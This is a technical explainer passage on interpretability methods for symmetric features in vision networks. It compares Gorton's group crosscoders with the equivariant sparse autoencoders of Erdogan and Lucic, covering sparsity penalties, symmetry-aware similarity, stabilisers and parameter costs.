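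A group crosscoder still uses a separate latent for each orientation of a curve, because ordinary photographs contain curves at many angles, and these produce different activations even before anyone rotates the image. A curve feature with 16 orientations takes 16 latents, as in an ordinary SAE. The dictionary is larger than an SAE's, but it contains the information needed to recognise that the 16 latents belong together.

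### How the penalty treats weak blocks

The two kinds of crosscoder weight the sparsity penalty differently. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each latent by the sum of its block lengths, while Gorton multiplies it by the length of the whole stack. A latent with only one block, of length 1, has a weight of 1 under both rules. With 32 such blocks, the weight is 32 under the sum but only $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ under the stack length, so Gorton's rule penalizes a latent much less for covering all the versions.

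The choice of penalty also affects blocks that are much shorter than the rest. Suppose the latent's value is fixed at 1, and $c_g$ are the block lengths that would minimise the reconstruction error alone. The summed penalty reduces each length to $c_g - \lambda/2$, or to zero if that would be negative. The joint penalty multiplies every length by the same factor, $1 - \lambda/(2\lVert c\rVert)$, where $\lVert c\rVert$ is the square root of $\sum_g c_g^2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and two blocks of lengths 1 and 0.15, the summed penalty gives lengths of 0.8 and 0, and the joint penalty gives 0.80 and 0.12.

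The summed penalty can thus erase a weak copy. This helps find differences between two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that the sum produces latents exclusive to one model, while the joint length does not. But the summed penalty can also create false differences. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces two such errors to the crosscoder's L1 loss, which made concepts present in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B seem unique to the chat version.

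Lindsey and colleagues recommend the joint length when layer-specific features are unimportant, because it better balances reconstruction error against the total number of active latents. It also seems better for studying symmetry, since it preserves the relative lengths of the blocks. Gorton does not test the alternative.

Features still compete for latents under either penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that when the dictionary is too small for all the features, training favours those shared by both models, because they reduce the error in both. The remaining latents, which are exclusive to one model, fire on more inputs and tend to become polysemantic. A group crosscoder may similarly underrepresent features that a network represents in only one orientation, because they explain less of the activations for the other 31 versions of the input. This would probably matter more in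 later layers, since rotated families are common in early ones.

### Collecting the activations

Gorton trained her crosscoder on mixed3b, the layer of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors. She used photographs from ImageNet and the dihedral group with 16 rotations and 16 reflections. A convolutional layer produces one activation vector for each cell of a grid laid over the image, so rotating the image also moves every detail to a different cell. To follow the details, her procedure:

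1. excludes cells outside a central circle;
2. draws ten cells at random from the untransformed image, favouring those with longer activation vectors;
3. runs the network on all 32 versions of the image;
4. applies the inverse transformation to each of the resulting grids, which returns every detail to its original cell;
5. takes the activation vectors at the ten chosen cells from all 32 grids.

Each cell provides one training example with 32 vectors. Training went through the data once, with $\lambda = 3\times10^{-7}$.

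The inverse transformation in step 4 moves activation vectors between cells but doesn't reorder the neurons within them. When a curve turns by 90 degrees, the vector that returns to the original cell still has activity in the neurons for the new orientation. The crosscoder has to learn this change in which neurons are active.

Step 4 is approximate for the 24 transformations that don't map the square grid exactly onto itself, so part of the error in those blocks comes from the approximation rather than the network.

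### Recognising a rotated copy

In a simple case with four rotations, each latent has four blocks. For a latent that detects a curve at 0 degrees, let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the network's directions for this curve at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The latent's blocks are then $[a, b, c, d]$.

Another latent detects the same curve at 90 degrees. Its direction in the untransformed image is $b$. Turning the image by 90 degrees brings the curve to 180 degrees, so the next block is $c$, and the last two are $d$ and $a$. The two latents have the same blocks in a shifted order. Features with more symmetry have repeated blocks:

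| What the latent detects | Blocks for 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° |
|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | $[a, b, c, d]$ |
| Curve at 90° | $[b, c, d, a]$ |
| Straight line | $[p, q, p, q]$ |
| Round blob | $[w, w, w, w]$ |

Ordinary cosine similarity can miss the relation between the two curves. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are perpendicular, the dot product of the dictionary vectors is $a\cdot b + b\cdot c + c\cdot d + d\cdot a = 0$, as if the latents had nothing in common. Gorton therefore compares them in every arrangement that the group allows and keeps the best match:

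$$S_{ij} = \max_{g\in G}\, \cos\big(D_i,\; g\cdot D_j\big).$$

Here $g\cdot D_j$ is $D_j$ with its blocks reordered and the numbers inside each block unchanged. Shifting $[b, c, d, a]$ by three places gives $[a, b, c, d]$, so the similarity of the two curve latents is 1.

The general rule for reordering follows from the same reasoning. Suppose one latent detects a feature and another detects its version $u$. If the image $x$ contains version $u$, then $gx$ contains version $gu$. The latent for the original feature has the direction of that version in its block for $gu$, so

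$$(u\cdot D)^{(g)} = D^{(gu)} .$$

Choosing the best of 32 arrangements raises the similarity even between unrelated latents. A similarity of 0.6, for example, is hard to interpret unless we know what similarity unrelated pairs typically have. Gorton reports the clusters based on these similarities but not the similarities themselves.

### Reflections

For reflections, the order of the operations matters. Write $a'$, $b'$, $c'$ and $d'$ for the directions of the horizontally flipped versions of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A latent for a lopsided feature, which differs from its mirror image at every angle, then has eight blocks:

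$$[\,a, b, c, d \;\,|\;\, a', b', c', d'\,].$$

The second half belongs to images that are first rotated and then flipped. Now consider the latent that detects the mirror image, $a'$. Flipping a picture reverses the direction in which its contents turn, so a counterclockwise quarter turn takes $a'$ to $d'$ rather than $b'$. The blocks of this latent are

$$[\,a', d', c', b' \;\,|\;\, a, d, c, b\,].$$

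The reflection acts on a dictionary vector by swapping its two halves and reversing the order of the blocks within each half, except that the first block of each half stays first.

The instructions in Gorton's paper list too many rotations and reflections. She writes the group with $2m$ elements as $D_{2m}$ and lists its rotations as $e, r, r^2, \dots, r^{2m}$, with a matching list of reflections. For $m = 16$, that gives 33 rotations instead of 16. Both lists should stop at the power $m-1$, which is 15 here.

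The other slip is in the rule for reflections, which reverses only the second half, giving $[a', b', c', d' \,|\, a, d, c, b]$. Flipping an image twice restores it, but applying this rule twice gives $[a, d, c, b \,|\, a', d', c', b']$ instead of the original. If the code followed the printed rule, it would underrate the similarity between mirrored copies of lopsided features. With 16 rotations and perpendicular directions of equal length, such a pair would score 18/32 ≈ 0.56 instead of 1. Simple curves would be largely unaffected because the mirror image of an arc is also one of its rotations.

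### Reading off the stabiliser

The blocks also show which transformations leave a feature unchanged. For this purpose, Gorton compares the blocks within a single dictionary vector and displays the cosine of every pair as a grid of colours. In the example with four rotations and perpendicular directions, the grids for the curve, the line and the blob are

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
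\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The cosine for $g$ and $h$ should be 1 when $g^{-1}h$ belongs to the feature's stabiliser. Each rotation in the stabiliser adds a diagonal stripe of 1s that wraps around the edges of the grid. The middle matrix has additional 1s because a half turn leaves the line unchanged.

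With reflections included, the grid has four quarters. The top left compares rotated versions with one another, the bottom right compares reflected versions with one another, and the other two compare rotated versions with reflected ones. A mirror symmetry appears in these two mixed quarters as a stripe that slants the opposite way to the main diagonal, because $r^j$ and $sr^k$ (a flip after $k$ steps of rotation) give the same version whenever $sr^{j+k}$ is in the stabiliser. An arc whose axis is one of the group's mirror lines should therefore show the main diagonal in the top-left and bottom-right quarters and an opposite stripe in the mixed ones. An S-shaped curve should show a half-turn stripe in the top-left and bottom-right quarters and no stripe in the mixed ones.

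Gorton shows the grids for three latents with progressively less curvature. The curve latents matched themselves only after a full rotation, while the line latent's grid had additional stripes at 180 degrees. These results agree with the earlier studies of single neurons, and they come from the dictionary itself, without anyone rotating test images for each neuron by hand. But the symmetry of these shapes was already known, and three examples don't show how reliable the method is for the rest of the dictionary.

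A numerical score would make it possible to check every latent. One option is to average the cosines along a stripe:

$$c_i(u) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(D^{(g)}_i,\, D^{(gu)}_i\big).$$

This should be close to 1 for every $u$ in the stabiliser of the feature and lower for other $u$. Gorton doesn't report such a score or count how many latents have each kind of symmetry. Cosine-based measures also ignore the lengths of the blocks, so a very short block counts as much as a long one, even though it means that the transformed feature leaves little consistent trace in the activations.

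### Do the latents form families?

Gorton mapped all the latents together using UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in a few dimensions and keeps similar ones close. She applied it to the similarities $S_{ij}$ to place the latents in four dimensions, then again to get a two-dimensional map. The latents formed distinct clusters, most of which corresponded to feature families that earlier researchers had proposed for this layer. Some clusters had an internal order. For example, the shapes in the cluster she labelled "divots and corners" ranged gradually from curved to angular.

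Gorton made a similar map for an ordinary SAE trained on all of mixed3b. It showed meaningful structure within some families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear. She concludes that group crosscoders separate the families better.

This comparison changed both the model and the similarity measure. For the SAE, she used ordinary cosine similarity, which is zero for two curve latents with perpendicular dictionary vectors. For the group crosscoder, she used the best match over all 32 group elements, which puts transformed copies together by design. The clearer clusters could therefore come mostly from the measure. Clustering the group crosscoder's latents with ordinary cosine similarity would help settle this.

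Another useful test would apply a symmetry-aware measure to the SAE. Gorton had worked on such a method before crosscoders appeared. She ran an existing SAE on all 32 versions of many images and listed the values of each latent. Reordering each image's 32 values then plays the same role as reordering blocks. The lists are difficult to analyse because they are so long (10,000 images would give 320,000 values per latent). A group crosscoder moves most of this computation into training. Gorton describes the earlier method but doesn't report its results, so there is no direct comparison.

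Gorton also evaluated the clusters informally, judging by eye how well they matched the known families. UMAP doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so a wide gap on the map doesn't measure how different two families are. She studied one layer of one network and didn't report how accurately the crosscoder reconstructs activations or how many latents are active at a time.

It is also hard to tell how much of the structure comes from the network. The blocks are averages of responses to transformed images, so two latents that detect the same pattern at different angles will have matching blocks for almost any function the layer computes, as long as the pattern appears in similar surroundings. High similarity is therefore good evidence that the dictionary contains both versions of the pattern, but weaker evidence that the network computes them in corresponding ways. It also doesn't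 show that a single matrix $\rho(g)$ connects all such pairs. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much structure the images alone can produce, but Gorton does not report this control.

### Later use

Ordinary crosscoders have attracted much more follow-up work. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core model-comparison results on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Other papers have found weaknesses. According to *fmxcoders*, the blocks of a standard crosscoder latent have similar lengths across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive its activation.

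In a group crosscoder, only the untransformed image can activate a latent, so block lengths also need careful interpretation. A long block for a quarter turn means that the activations for the turned image are predictable from the original, not that the latent would respond to the turned image. The latent for a curve at 0 degrees normally wouldn't, because the turned curve is at 90 degrees and activates a different latent.

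Gorton suggested extending group crosscoders to scaling, hue shifts and data other than images, but no such extension seems to have appeared. Michaud and colleagues, including Gorton, cite the method as related work but don't use it. Apart from Gorton, only Erdogan and Lucic appear to have published work that uses it. They wrote their own implementation as a baseline for equivariant SAEs.

Erdogan and Lucic describe the group crosscoder as invariant by construction because it is trained only on canonical inputs. A canonical input is the member of each orbit chosen as the untransformed version, which for Gorton is the photograph as it appears in ImageNet. The description is correct in that each orbit gets a single code, computed from its canonical input. But the encoder itself is not invariant, and will generally produce a different code if given the activations for a rotated photograph.

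## How does an equivariant sparse autoencoder separate a feature from its orientation?

An equivariant SAE stores each feature in one orientation and produces the others with matrices shared by all features. A group crosscoder instead gives every latent its own dictionary vector for every transformation. Erdogan and Lucic replace those vectors with one matrix for each basic transformation, such as a quarter turn. This works only if rotating the image changes the network's activations in the same way every time.

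### The linear representation hypothesis under symmetries

Erdogan and Lucic extend the linear representation hypothesis to transformed inputs. If $x$ is the canonical input of its orbit, then

$$h(gx) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,D_i \quad\text{for every } g \in G .$$

The coefficients are the same for every $g$, and only the directions change. The formula combines the ordinary hypothesis for canonical inputs with linear equivariance.

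It makes three assumptions about how a transformation changes the activations:

- The change is linear.
- It does not depend on the input, so the same matrix works for a photograph of a dog and one of a wheel.
- It is the same for every feature.

The last assumption matters only when features are in superposition. If the feature directions are linearly independent, some matrix maps them to any chosen vectors. A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ linearly independent directions, and the targets of $n$ such directions determine the whole matrix, so the targets of any further features must be consistent with it.

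Suppose a horizontal flip swaps two mirrored snout features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix must swap the two coordinates. If the same two neurons also represent a colour with direction (0.6, −0.8), the matrix sends it to (−0.8, 0.6), which is almost its opposite. But flipping an image doesn't change its colours, so no single matrix can transform all three features correctly.

Invariant features are not a problem in themselves, since they simply satisfy $\rho(g)D_i = D_i$.

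### An invariant code and a matrix that restores the rotation

The model has two parts. The first is an SAE that Erdogan and Lucic train to map the activations for every version of an input to those for the canonical input. The second is a set of learned matrices, one for each generator of the group. Generators are elements from which one can build all the others. A quarter turn $r$ and a flip $s$ generate all eight elements of the dihedral group with four rotations. If $M$ is the matrix for $r$ and $R$ the matrix for $s$, then the reconstruction for an image that someone has flipped $q$ times and then turned $p$ times is

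$$\hat h(r^p s^q x) = M^p R^q \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i D_i\Big).$$

The four curve neurons from the earlier example show how this works for rotations alone. The canonical image contains a strong curve at 0 degrees and a faint one at 90, so its activations are (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0). Let the dictionary contain $D_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $D_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, and let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero. If someone turns the image by 180 degrees:

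1. The network produces the activations (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3).
2. A perfectly trained encoder turns them into the code (0.9, 0.3), which is also its code for the unturned image.
3. The decoder computes $0.9D_1 + 0.3D_2 = (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0)$, the canonical reconstruction.
4. Applying $M$ once gives (0, 0.9, 0.3, 0), and applying it again gives (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3), the activations for the turned image.

An ordinary SAE would have used two other latents, one for a curve at 180 degrees and one for a curve at 270.

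The code doesn't record the half turn, but it does record that the two curves are at right angles, which is true however the image is turned. Like a group crosscoder, an equivariant SAE trained on ordinary photographs would still need a latent for each angle at which curves occur. It saves the most latents when each image shows one object in a standard position.

The matrices also show how each feature transforms. $M^pD_i$ is the predicted direction of feature $i$ after $p$ quarter turns. If $MD_i \approx D_i$, the feature is invariant under rotation. If $M^2D_i \approx D_i$ but $MD_i \not\approx D_i$, it repeats after a half turn, as a straight line does. Gorton gets the same information by comparing the blocks of a dictionary vector, but training fits each block separately. In the equivariant autoencoder, every feature uses the same $M$, so an error in $M$ can affect the apparent symmetry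 of all of them.

The design follows the autoencoders that Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022) built for images, point clouds and other data in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations*. Their encoder also produces an invariant code, but the decoder can recover an input from this code only up to a transformation, so they trained another function to predict the missing group element from the input. Erdogan and Lucic's model has no such function, so someone has to supply $p$ and $q$.

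### Three losses for invariance

Write $f(h)$ for the code that the encoder computes from $h$, and $F(h) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h) D_i$ for the resulting reconstruction. Besides reconstructing canonical activations from themselves, the SAE must treat transformed activations in the same way. Erdogan and Lucic compare three losses for this purpose, each with a weight of 1:

| Loss | Quantity to minimise | Weights it updates |
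|---|---|---|
| Canonical reconstruction | $\lVert F(h(gx)) - h(x)\rVert^2$ | Encoder and decoder |
| Latent invariance | $\lVert f(h(gx)) - f(h(x))\rVert^2$ | Encoder only |
| Output invariance | $\lVert F(h(gx)) - F(h(x))\rVert^2$ | Encoder and decoder |

The canonical loss comes from *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* by Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher, which trains an autoencoder on pairs of images related by a known group element $g$. The autoencoder encodes the first image, applies $g$ to part of the code, and decodes the result, which should match the second image. Erdogan and Lucic also reconstruct one member of an orbit from another, but their target is always the canonical member, so the code can stay the same for the whole orbit.

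An encoder that returned zero for every input would minimize both the latent and output losses, so the reconstruction error on canonical inputs is also needed to rule out this solution.

Only the latent loss directly compares the codes, which researchers interpret. The other two losses allow different codes for different orientations, as long as the decoder turns them into the same vector. This can easily happen in a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions. For example, if $D_3 = 0.6D_1 + 0.8D_2$, the codes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give identical reconstructions.

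As with the L1 penalty, training can reduce the latent loss just by shrinking the latents, unless the dictionary vectors have fixed lengths.

### Why the encoder needs two layers

An ordinary SAE encoder computes each latent from a weighted sum $w\cdot h + b$. For that sum to be the same at every orientation, $w\cdot\rho(g)h$ must equal $w\cdot h$ for every $g$. Averaging over the group then gives

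$$w\cdot h = w\cdot \bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\rho(g)h ,$$

so the latent depends only on the average of all the transformed activations. For the four curve neurons, every entry of $\bar h$ is the mean of the four activations, and an invariant latent can't respond to anything else.

An invariant one-layer encoder can't always tell different features apart. Suppose a curve produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and a faint straight line, which looks the same after a half turn, produces (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Both have a mean of 0.25, so any such encoder gives them the same code.

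A second layer solves the problem. The first layer can have four units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_k - 0.6)$ and a fifth that computes $\sum_k h_k$. At every orientation, the curve gives 0.4 in one of the first four units, the line gives zero in all four, and both give 1 in the fifth. The second layer can then compute a curve latent as 2.5 times the sum of the first four units, and a line latent as the fifth unit minus the curve latent. The resulting codes are (1, 0) for the curve and (0, 1) for the line at every orientation.

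This small encoder works only at the strengths in the example. It would misclassify a curve of strength 0.5 as a line, so a realistic encoder needs many more units. The 2025 version of the paper used 512 in the first layer, and only the equivariant SAEs had a second layer. In the extended version, the ordinary SAEs also have two-layer encoders. The first layer of every SAE there has 128 units for real network activations and 64 for simulated data. The extra layer makes latents harder to interpret, because no single weight vector shows which activations turn a latent on.

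### Fitting the matrices

For rotations, training fits $M$ to activations from before and after a known turn by minimising

$$\mathcal L_M = \sum_x\sum_p \big\lVert M^p h(x) - h(r^p x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

With reflections, the prediction becomes $M^pR^q h(x)$. This loss doesn't involve the SAE, and the three losses above don't involve $M$ or $R$, so the matrices and the SAE can be trained separately. This makes it possible to check how well a matrix describes the rotation before training an SAE. But separate training can't adjust the matrices or the SAE to compensate for errors in the other. $M$ is trained on real activations but later applied to the SAE's reconstructions, and if it stretches some directions, it magnifies reconstruction errors along them.

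Erdogan and Lucic initialize $M$ to the identity, which is already correct for an invariant layer, so training only has to learn how far the activations depart from invariance. The powers of a random matrix can grow or shrink quickly, and starting at the identity avoids this. A zero matrix would also be a poor choice, because the gradient of $M^p$ would be zero for every $p$ above 1.

### Finding the rotation of a new image

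During training, $p$ is known because the researcher makes the rotated images. For a new image, the encoder can compute the code without $p$, and the code is enough to classify galaxies or blood cells by type. Reconstructing the activations requires $p$, as does any task that depends on orientation.

Supplying $p$ by hand complicates comparisons with ordinary SAEs, because the restored reconstruction contains orientation information that came from the researcher. A classifier trained on the reconstruction can use that information, whereas an ordinary SAE has to get the orientation from the activations.

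An equivariant sparse autoencoder could predict the group element with the function that Winter and colleagues use. For rotations in a plane, they train a network to produce a vector of length 1 that turns with the input, and read the angle from its direction. This function can determine the element only up to the stabiliser, the set of transformations that leave the input unchanged. For a square, it can't distinguish an angle from the same angle plus 90 degrees, which is harmless because both give the same square.

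The network that produces the vector must be equivariant by construction, so its designer needs to know how the group acts on its input. This is a problem for activations because their $\rho(g)$ is only an estimate, but the network could take the image as input instead. Jin and colleagues criticise the approach for requiring a special architecture for each group, and they left it out of one comparison because no suitable layers were available for changes in image contrast.

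Another option is canonicalisation, which brings an image into a standard orientation before the main network processes it. The software library Equiadapt adds a learned version of this step to existing networks, including large pretrained ones. It can also undo the transformation on the network's output, much as $M^p$ restores the rotation after the SAE. Erdogan and Lucic use neither method.

For a small group, one could try every element. With four rotations, this means computing the canonical reconstruction once, applying $M$ zero to three times, and keeping the result closest to the actual activations. The choice of orientation becomes unreliable when the reconstruction error is as large as the difference between two orientations.

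### Data with no natural upright

The canonical orientation determines what the SAE must reconstruct. For a shape in a synthetic image, an upright version can be defined, but a galaxy has no upright version. If each galaxy's canonical version is the image in the dataset, similar galaxies will have canonical versions at different angles.

Suppose the dataset contains the same kind of galaxy at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees equally often. An invariant encoder gives all four the same code, so the decoder can produce only one vector to match four different activation vectors. The vector with the smallest squared error is their average. With the curve neurons, that average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which leaves a squared error of 0.75 for a curve of strength 1. Applying $M$ to the average doesn't reduce this error, because a rotation leaves the average unchanged.

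A flexible encoder could avoid this on the training images by memorising small differences between galaxies, but that wouldn't help on new images. The averaged code may still identify the galaxy's type, which doesn't depend on orientation, but the decoder can't reconstruct the activations accurately from it.

The extended version of Erdogan and Lucic's paper partly examines the choice of canonical input. In simulated data, they chose the canonical version of each feature at random instead of keeping it fixed, which made the canonical features overlap more. Each feature still had only one canonical version in a given run, so the test doesn't cover datasets in which the same object appears at several angles.

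Winter and colleagues' model avoids the conflict because it learns its canonical orientation during training instead of taking it from the dataset. The decoder converges on an orientation, which may differ between training runs, and the group function learns to measure rotations relative to it. Two identical galaxies at different angles then share a code and differ only in the predicted rotation. An equivariant SAE could therefore solve both problems by predicting $p$, provided that the predicted $p$ was also used in training.

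### Should four quarter turns give the identity?

Four quarter turns return an image exactly to its starting position, but nothing in $\mathcal L_M$ ensures that $M^4$ is the identity matrix $I$. Erdogan and Lucic raised this constraint as future work in 2025, and the extended version still learns $M$ without it. The right exponent is the number of rotations, not the size of the group. For the dihedral group with four rotations, the matrices should satisfy

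$$M^4 = I, \qquad R^2 = I, \qquad RMR = M^{-1}.$$

The last equation holds because flipping an image before and after a quarter turn reverses the direction of the turn.

One reason to enforce the constraint $M^4 = I$ is that it would prevent noise from shrinking $M$. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the activations follows the rotation exactly and the rest is noise, equally strong in every direction and independent for each version of the image. Least squares then makes $M$ smaller than the true matrix, because a smaller matrix passes on less noise. Fitting one, two and three turns together gives about 0.955 times the true matrix, so $M^4 \approx 0.83I$, and a reconstruction turned three times has 87% of its proper length. If only half the variance follows the rotation, the factor is about 0.71 and the length falls to 36%.

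Jin and colleagues design their model so that the group law holds exactly. To represent a cyclic group, they divide the changing part of the code into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by the same angle, which is 90 degrees for a quarter turn. They can do this because their encoder learns the code together with the action. An equivariant SAE must fit the activations of an already trained network, which may transform in other ways. For example, the direction (1, −1, 1, −1) in the four curve neurons reverses its sign at each quarter turn, but rotating pairs of numbers by 90 degrees never reverses the sign of a direction.

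A more general construction would be $M = SBS^{-1}$, where $S$ is any invertible matrix and $B$ is block-diagonal with three kinds of block: 1 for directions that stay fixed, −1 for directions that change sign, and 2×2 rotations by 90 degrees. Every real matrix with $M^4 = I$ has this form. One would have to choose the number of each kind of block before training. The eigenvalues of a freely fitted $M$ should lie near 1, −1 and $\pm i$, so they could guide that choice.

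Fitting $M$ freely at first also provides a check on the fit. Four quarter turns leave the image unchanged, so if $M^4$ differs from the identity on the activations, noise or nonlinearity has affected the fit. Constraining $M^4$ to be the identity removes this check without making the network's response more linear. For rotations smaller than 90 degrees, interpolation prevents even the image rotations from composing exactly, so an exact constraint would be harder to justify.

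## How are these constructions related, and what does each cost?

If a layer responds exactly linearly to the group, the group crosscoder stores the same vectors many times. Removing the repetition gives a dictionary of tied copies, and one further restriction gives the equivariant SAE. This relation follows in a few steps from the definitions in Gorton and in Erdogan and Lucic, though neither paper derives it.

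### From separate blocks to shared matrices

Suppose that $h(gx) = \rho(g)h(x)$ holds for every input, and take the codes of a trained group crosscoder as given. The best blocks for the untransformed images solve a least-squares problem. The best blocks for $g$ solve the same problem with every target multiplied by $\rho(g)$, and the solution is linear in the targets. With $e$ for the identity, it follows that

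$$D^{(g)}_i = \rho(g)\, D^{(e)}_i .$$

Each latent therefore has only one free vector, its first block, which determines the others. Gorton's sparsity penalty preserves this relation because it shrinks all of a latent's blocks in the same proportion. The summed penalty of Lindsey and colleagues generally does so only when $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths.

The reordering rule for matching copies comes from comparing their blocks. If a latent detects a feature with direction $d$, the latent for the same feature turned by $u$ has first block $\rho(u)d$. Its block for $g$ is $\rho(g)\rho(u)d = \rho(gu)d$, which is the original latent's block for $gu$. The extra blocks add no information, so a feature with 32 versions fills 32 latents with 32 blocks each, or 1,024 vectors, of which only 32 are distinct.

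To remove the repetition, store one template $d_k$ for each family and produce the rest with $\rho$. The reconstruction of $h(x)$ becomes

$$\sum_k \sum_{u\in G} a_k(u)\,\rho(u)\,d_k ,$$

which is the dictionary of tied copies from earlier sparse coding, applied to activations instead of pixels.

The equivariant SAE adds the restriction that all active copies share a single group element $g$. Then $a_k(u)$ equals $z_k$ when $u = g$ and zero otherwise, and the matrix comes out of the sum:

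$$\sum_k z_k\,\rho(g)\,d_k = \rho(g)\sum_k z_k\, d_k .$$

Since the researcher supplies $g$, the code needs only the numbers $z_k$, one for each family.

### One rotation for the whole image

This last step saves the most latents, but it restricts what the model can represent. Three features that can each take four angles have 64 possible combinations. Tied copies can represent all 64, but a single rotation of fixed directions produces only four.

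To see why no choice of coefficients helps, take two features with directions $a$ and $b$, and let $r$ be a quarter turn. Assume that the eight vectors obtained by rotating $a$ and $b$ are linearly independent. An image with the first feature upright and the second turned by 90 degrees has the activations $a + \rho(r)b$. One rotation of the two fixed directions can only give

$$z_1\,\rho(g)\,a + z_2\,\rho(g)\,b .$$

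Matching the first term requires $g = e$, and matching the second requires $g = r$. The dictionary therefore needs $\rho(r)b$ as a third vector, unless $b$ is invariant under rotation, in which case $\rho(r)b$ is $b$ itself. One could define the canonical image as the one with the first feature upright, but that saves latents only for that feature.

The synthetic images that Erdogan and Lucic use avoid this difficulty. Each image has one of eight shapes in each quadrant, and rotating the whole image rotates all four shapes together. Six of the shapes have four distinct orientations and the other two have two, which gives 112 combinations of shape, quadrant and orientation. Upright images contain only 32 of these, because each shape's orientation is fixed. With one latent per combination, an equivariant SAE needs 32 latents and an ordinary SAE needs 112. If the shapes rotated independently,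 upright images would contain all 112 combinations, and both SAEs would need 112 latents.

Even then, a researcher could use the matrices to find latents that are copies of one another by comparing $D_i$ with $M^pR^qD_j$ for every $p$ and $q$, much as Gorton compares reordered blocks. This would also work on the dictionary of an ordinary SAE, because the matrices are trained separately from the SAE. Erdogan and Lucic list the use of $M$ for labelling features as future work.

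### What each construction costs

In the table, $n$ is the number of neurons and $m$ is the number of distinct versions of a feature.

| | Ordinary SAE | Group crosscoder | Tied copies | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | 1 if canonical inputs show it at one angle, otherwise up to $m$ |
| Decoder parameters | $n$ per latent | $\lvert G\rvert n$ per latent | $n$ per feature | $n$ per latent, plus $n^2$ for each generator |
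| Must $\rho(g)$ be known? | No | No | Yes | No, but training must fit it |
| Does the code show orientation? | Yes, once someone has matched the copies | Yes, once someone has matched the blocks | Yes, directly | Only relative to the canonical input |
| Effect of inexact symmetry | None, since training fits each copy separately | Small, since training fits each block separately | Every copy inherits the error | The code can stay accurate, but restored reconstructions inherit the error |

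For example, for a layer with 480 neurons and the dihedral group with 16 rotations (32 elements), a group crosscoder needs 32 × 480 = 15,360 decoder parameters per latent. An equivariant SAE needs only 480 per latent, plus two shared matrices with 480² = 230,400 entries each. It saves 14,880 parameters per latent, so with 31 or more latents the savings exceed the parameters added by the matrices.

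With two generators, the matrices need fewer parameters than the blocks once the dictionary has more than $2n/(\lvert G\rvert - 1)$ latents. This threshold falls as the group gets larger and rises as the layer gets wider. In Erdogan and Lucic's study of galaxy images, which used 256 neurons and the dihedral group with four rotations, the matrices need fewer parameters from 74 latents upwards. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than that.

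The comparison with an ordinary SAE depends more on the data. If every feature has 32 versions but canonical images show only one of them, the ordinary SAE also uses 15,360 decoder parameters per feature, and the break-even point is again 31 features. With 16 versions per feature, the break-even point is 64 features. If canonical images show the features at every angle, the equivariant SAE needs as many latents as the ordinary one, and its 460,800 matrix entries are additional parameters.

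A two-layer encoder with 128 hidden units has 61,440 shared weights plus 128 per latent. A single-layer encoder has 480 weights per latent, so the two-layer encoder is smaller when there are more than about 175 latents.

An equivariant SAE's matrices save storage but not computation. With 32 active latents, a group crosscoder reconstructs all 32 versions of an input in about 490,000 multiplications. An equivariant SAE needs about 7.2 million, because it computes the canonical reconstruction and then applies a matrix 31 times. But the group crosscoder's loss requires running the network on all 32 versions of every image, while an equivariant SAE's losses involve one transformation at a time, so training can sample transformations at random.

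A dictionary of tied copies built with *fitted* matrices would need no more decoder parameters than an equivariant SAE. It would let features turn independently, and its code would show their orientations. However, the code would be longer, with up to 32 latents per template. Ghosh and colleagues consider listing all the copies impractical for large groups. Nobody appears to have built such a model for activations. Erdogan and Lucic object that the exact symmetries in group-equivariant dictionary learning cannot be enforced on activations unless the network is strictly equivariant. That rules out exact copies, but their own matrices could provide approximate ones.

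### Where the errors go

Let $\varepsilon_g(x)$ be the part of the response that the matrix misses, so that $h(gx) = \rho(g)h(x) + \varepsilon_g(x)$. The earlier formula for the best block of a latent that is active on its own then gives

$$D^{(g)}_i = \rho(g)D^{(e)}_i + \frac{\sum_x z_i(x)\,\varepsilon_g(x)}{\sum_x z_i(x)^2} .$$

The second term is the error that recurs whenever the feature appears. Unlike a shared matrix, a group crosscoder can correct this error for each feature. How much this matters depends on the network. The matrices that Erdogan and Lucic fitted explain between 88% and 99.8% of the variance in the transformed activations.

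The code of an equivariant SAE is less prone to this error, because the encoder is nonlinear and its training doesn't use $M$ or $R$. The encoder can learn to give two activation vectors the same code even if no matrix maps one to the other. The error still occurs when the matrices are used to restore the orientation.

A trained group crosscoder would also allow a direct test of linearity. For each $g$, one could fit a single matrix that maps every latent's first block to its block for $g$, then measure the error. The test needs more latents than neurons, because otherwise a matrix can fit perfectly whatever the network does. With 480 neurons and several thousand latents, a small error would be evidence that the same linear map transforms all the features. Gorton doesn't report such a fit.

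### When a rotation changes lengths

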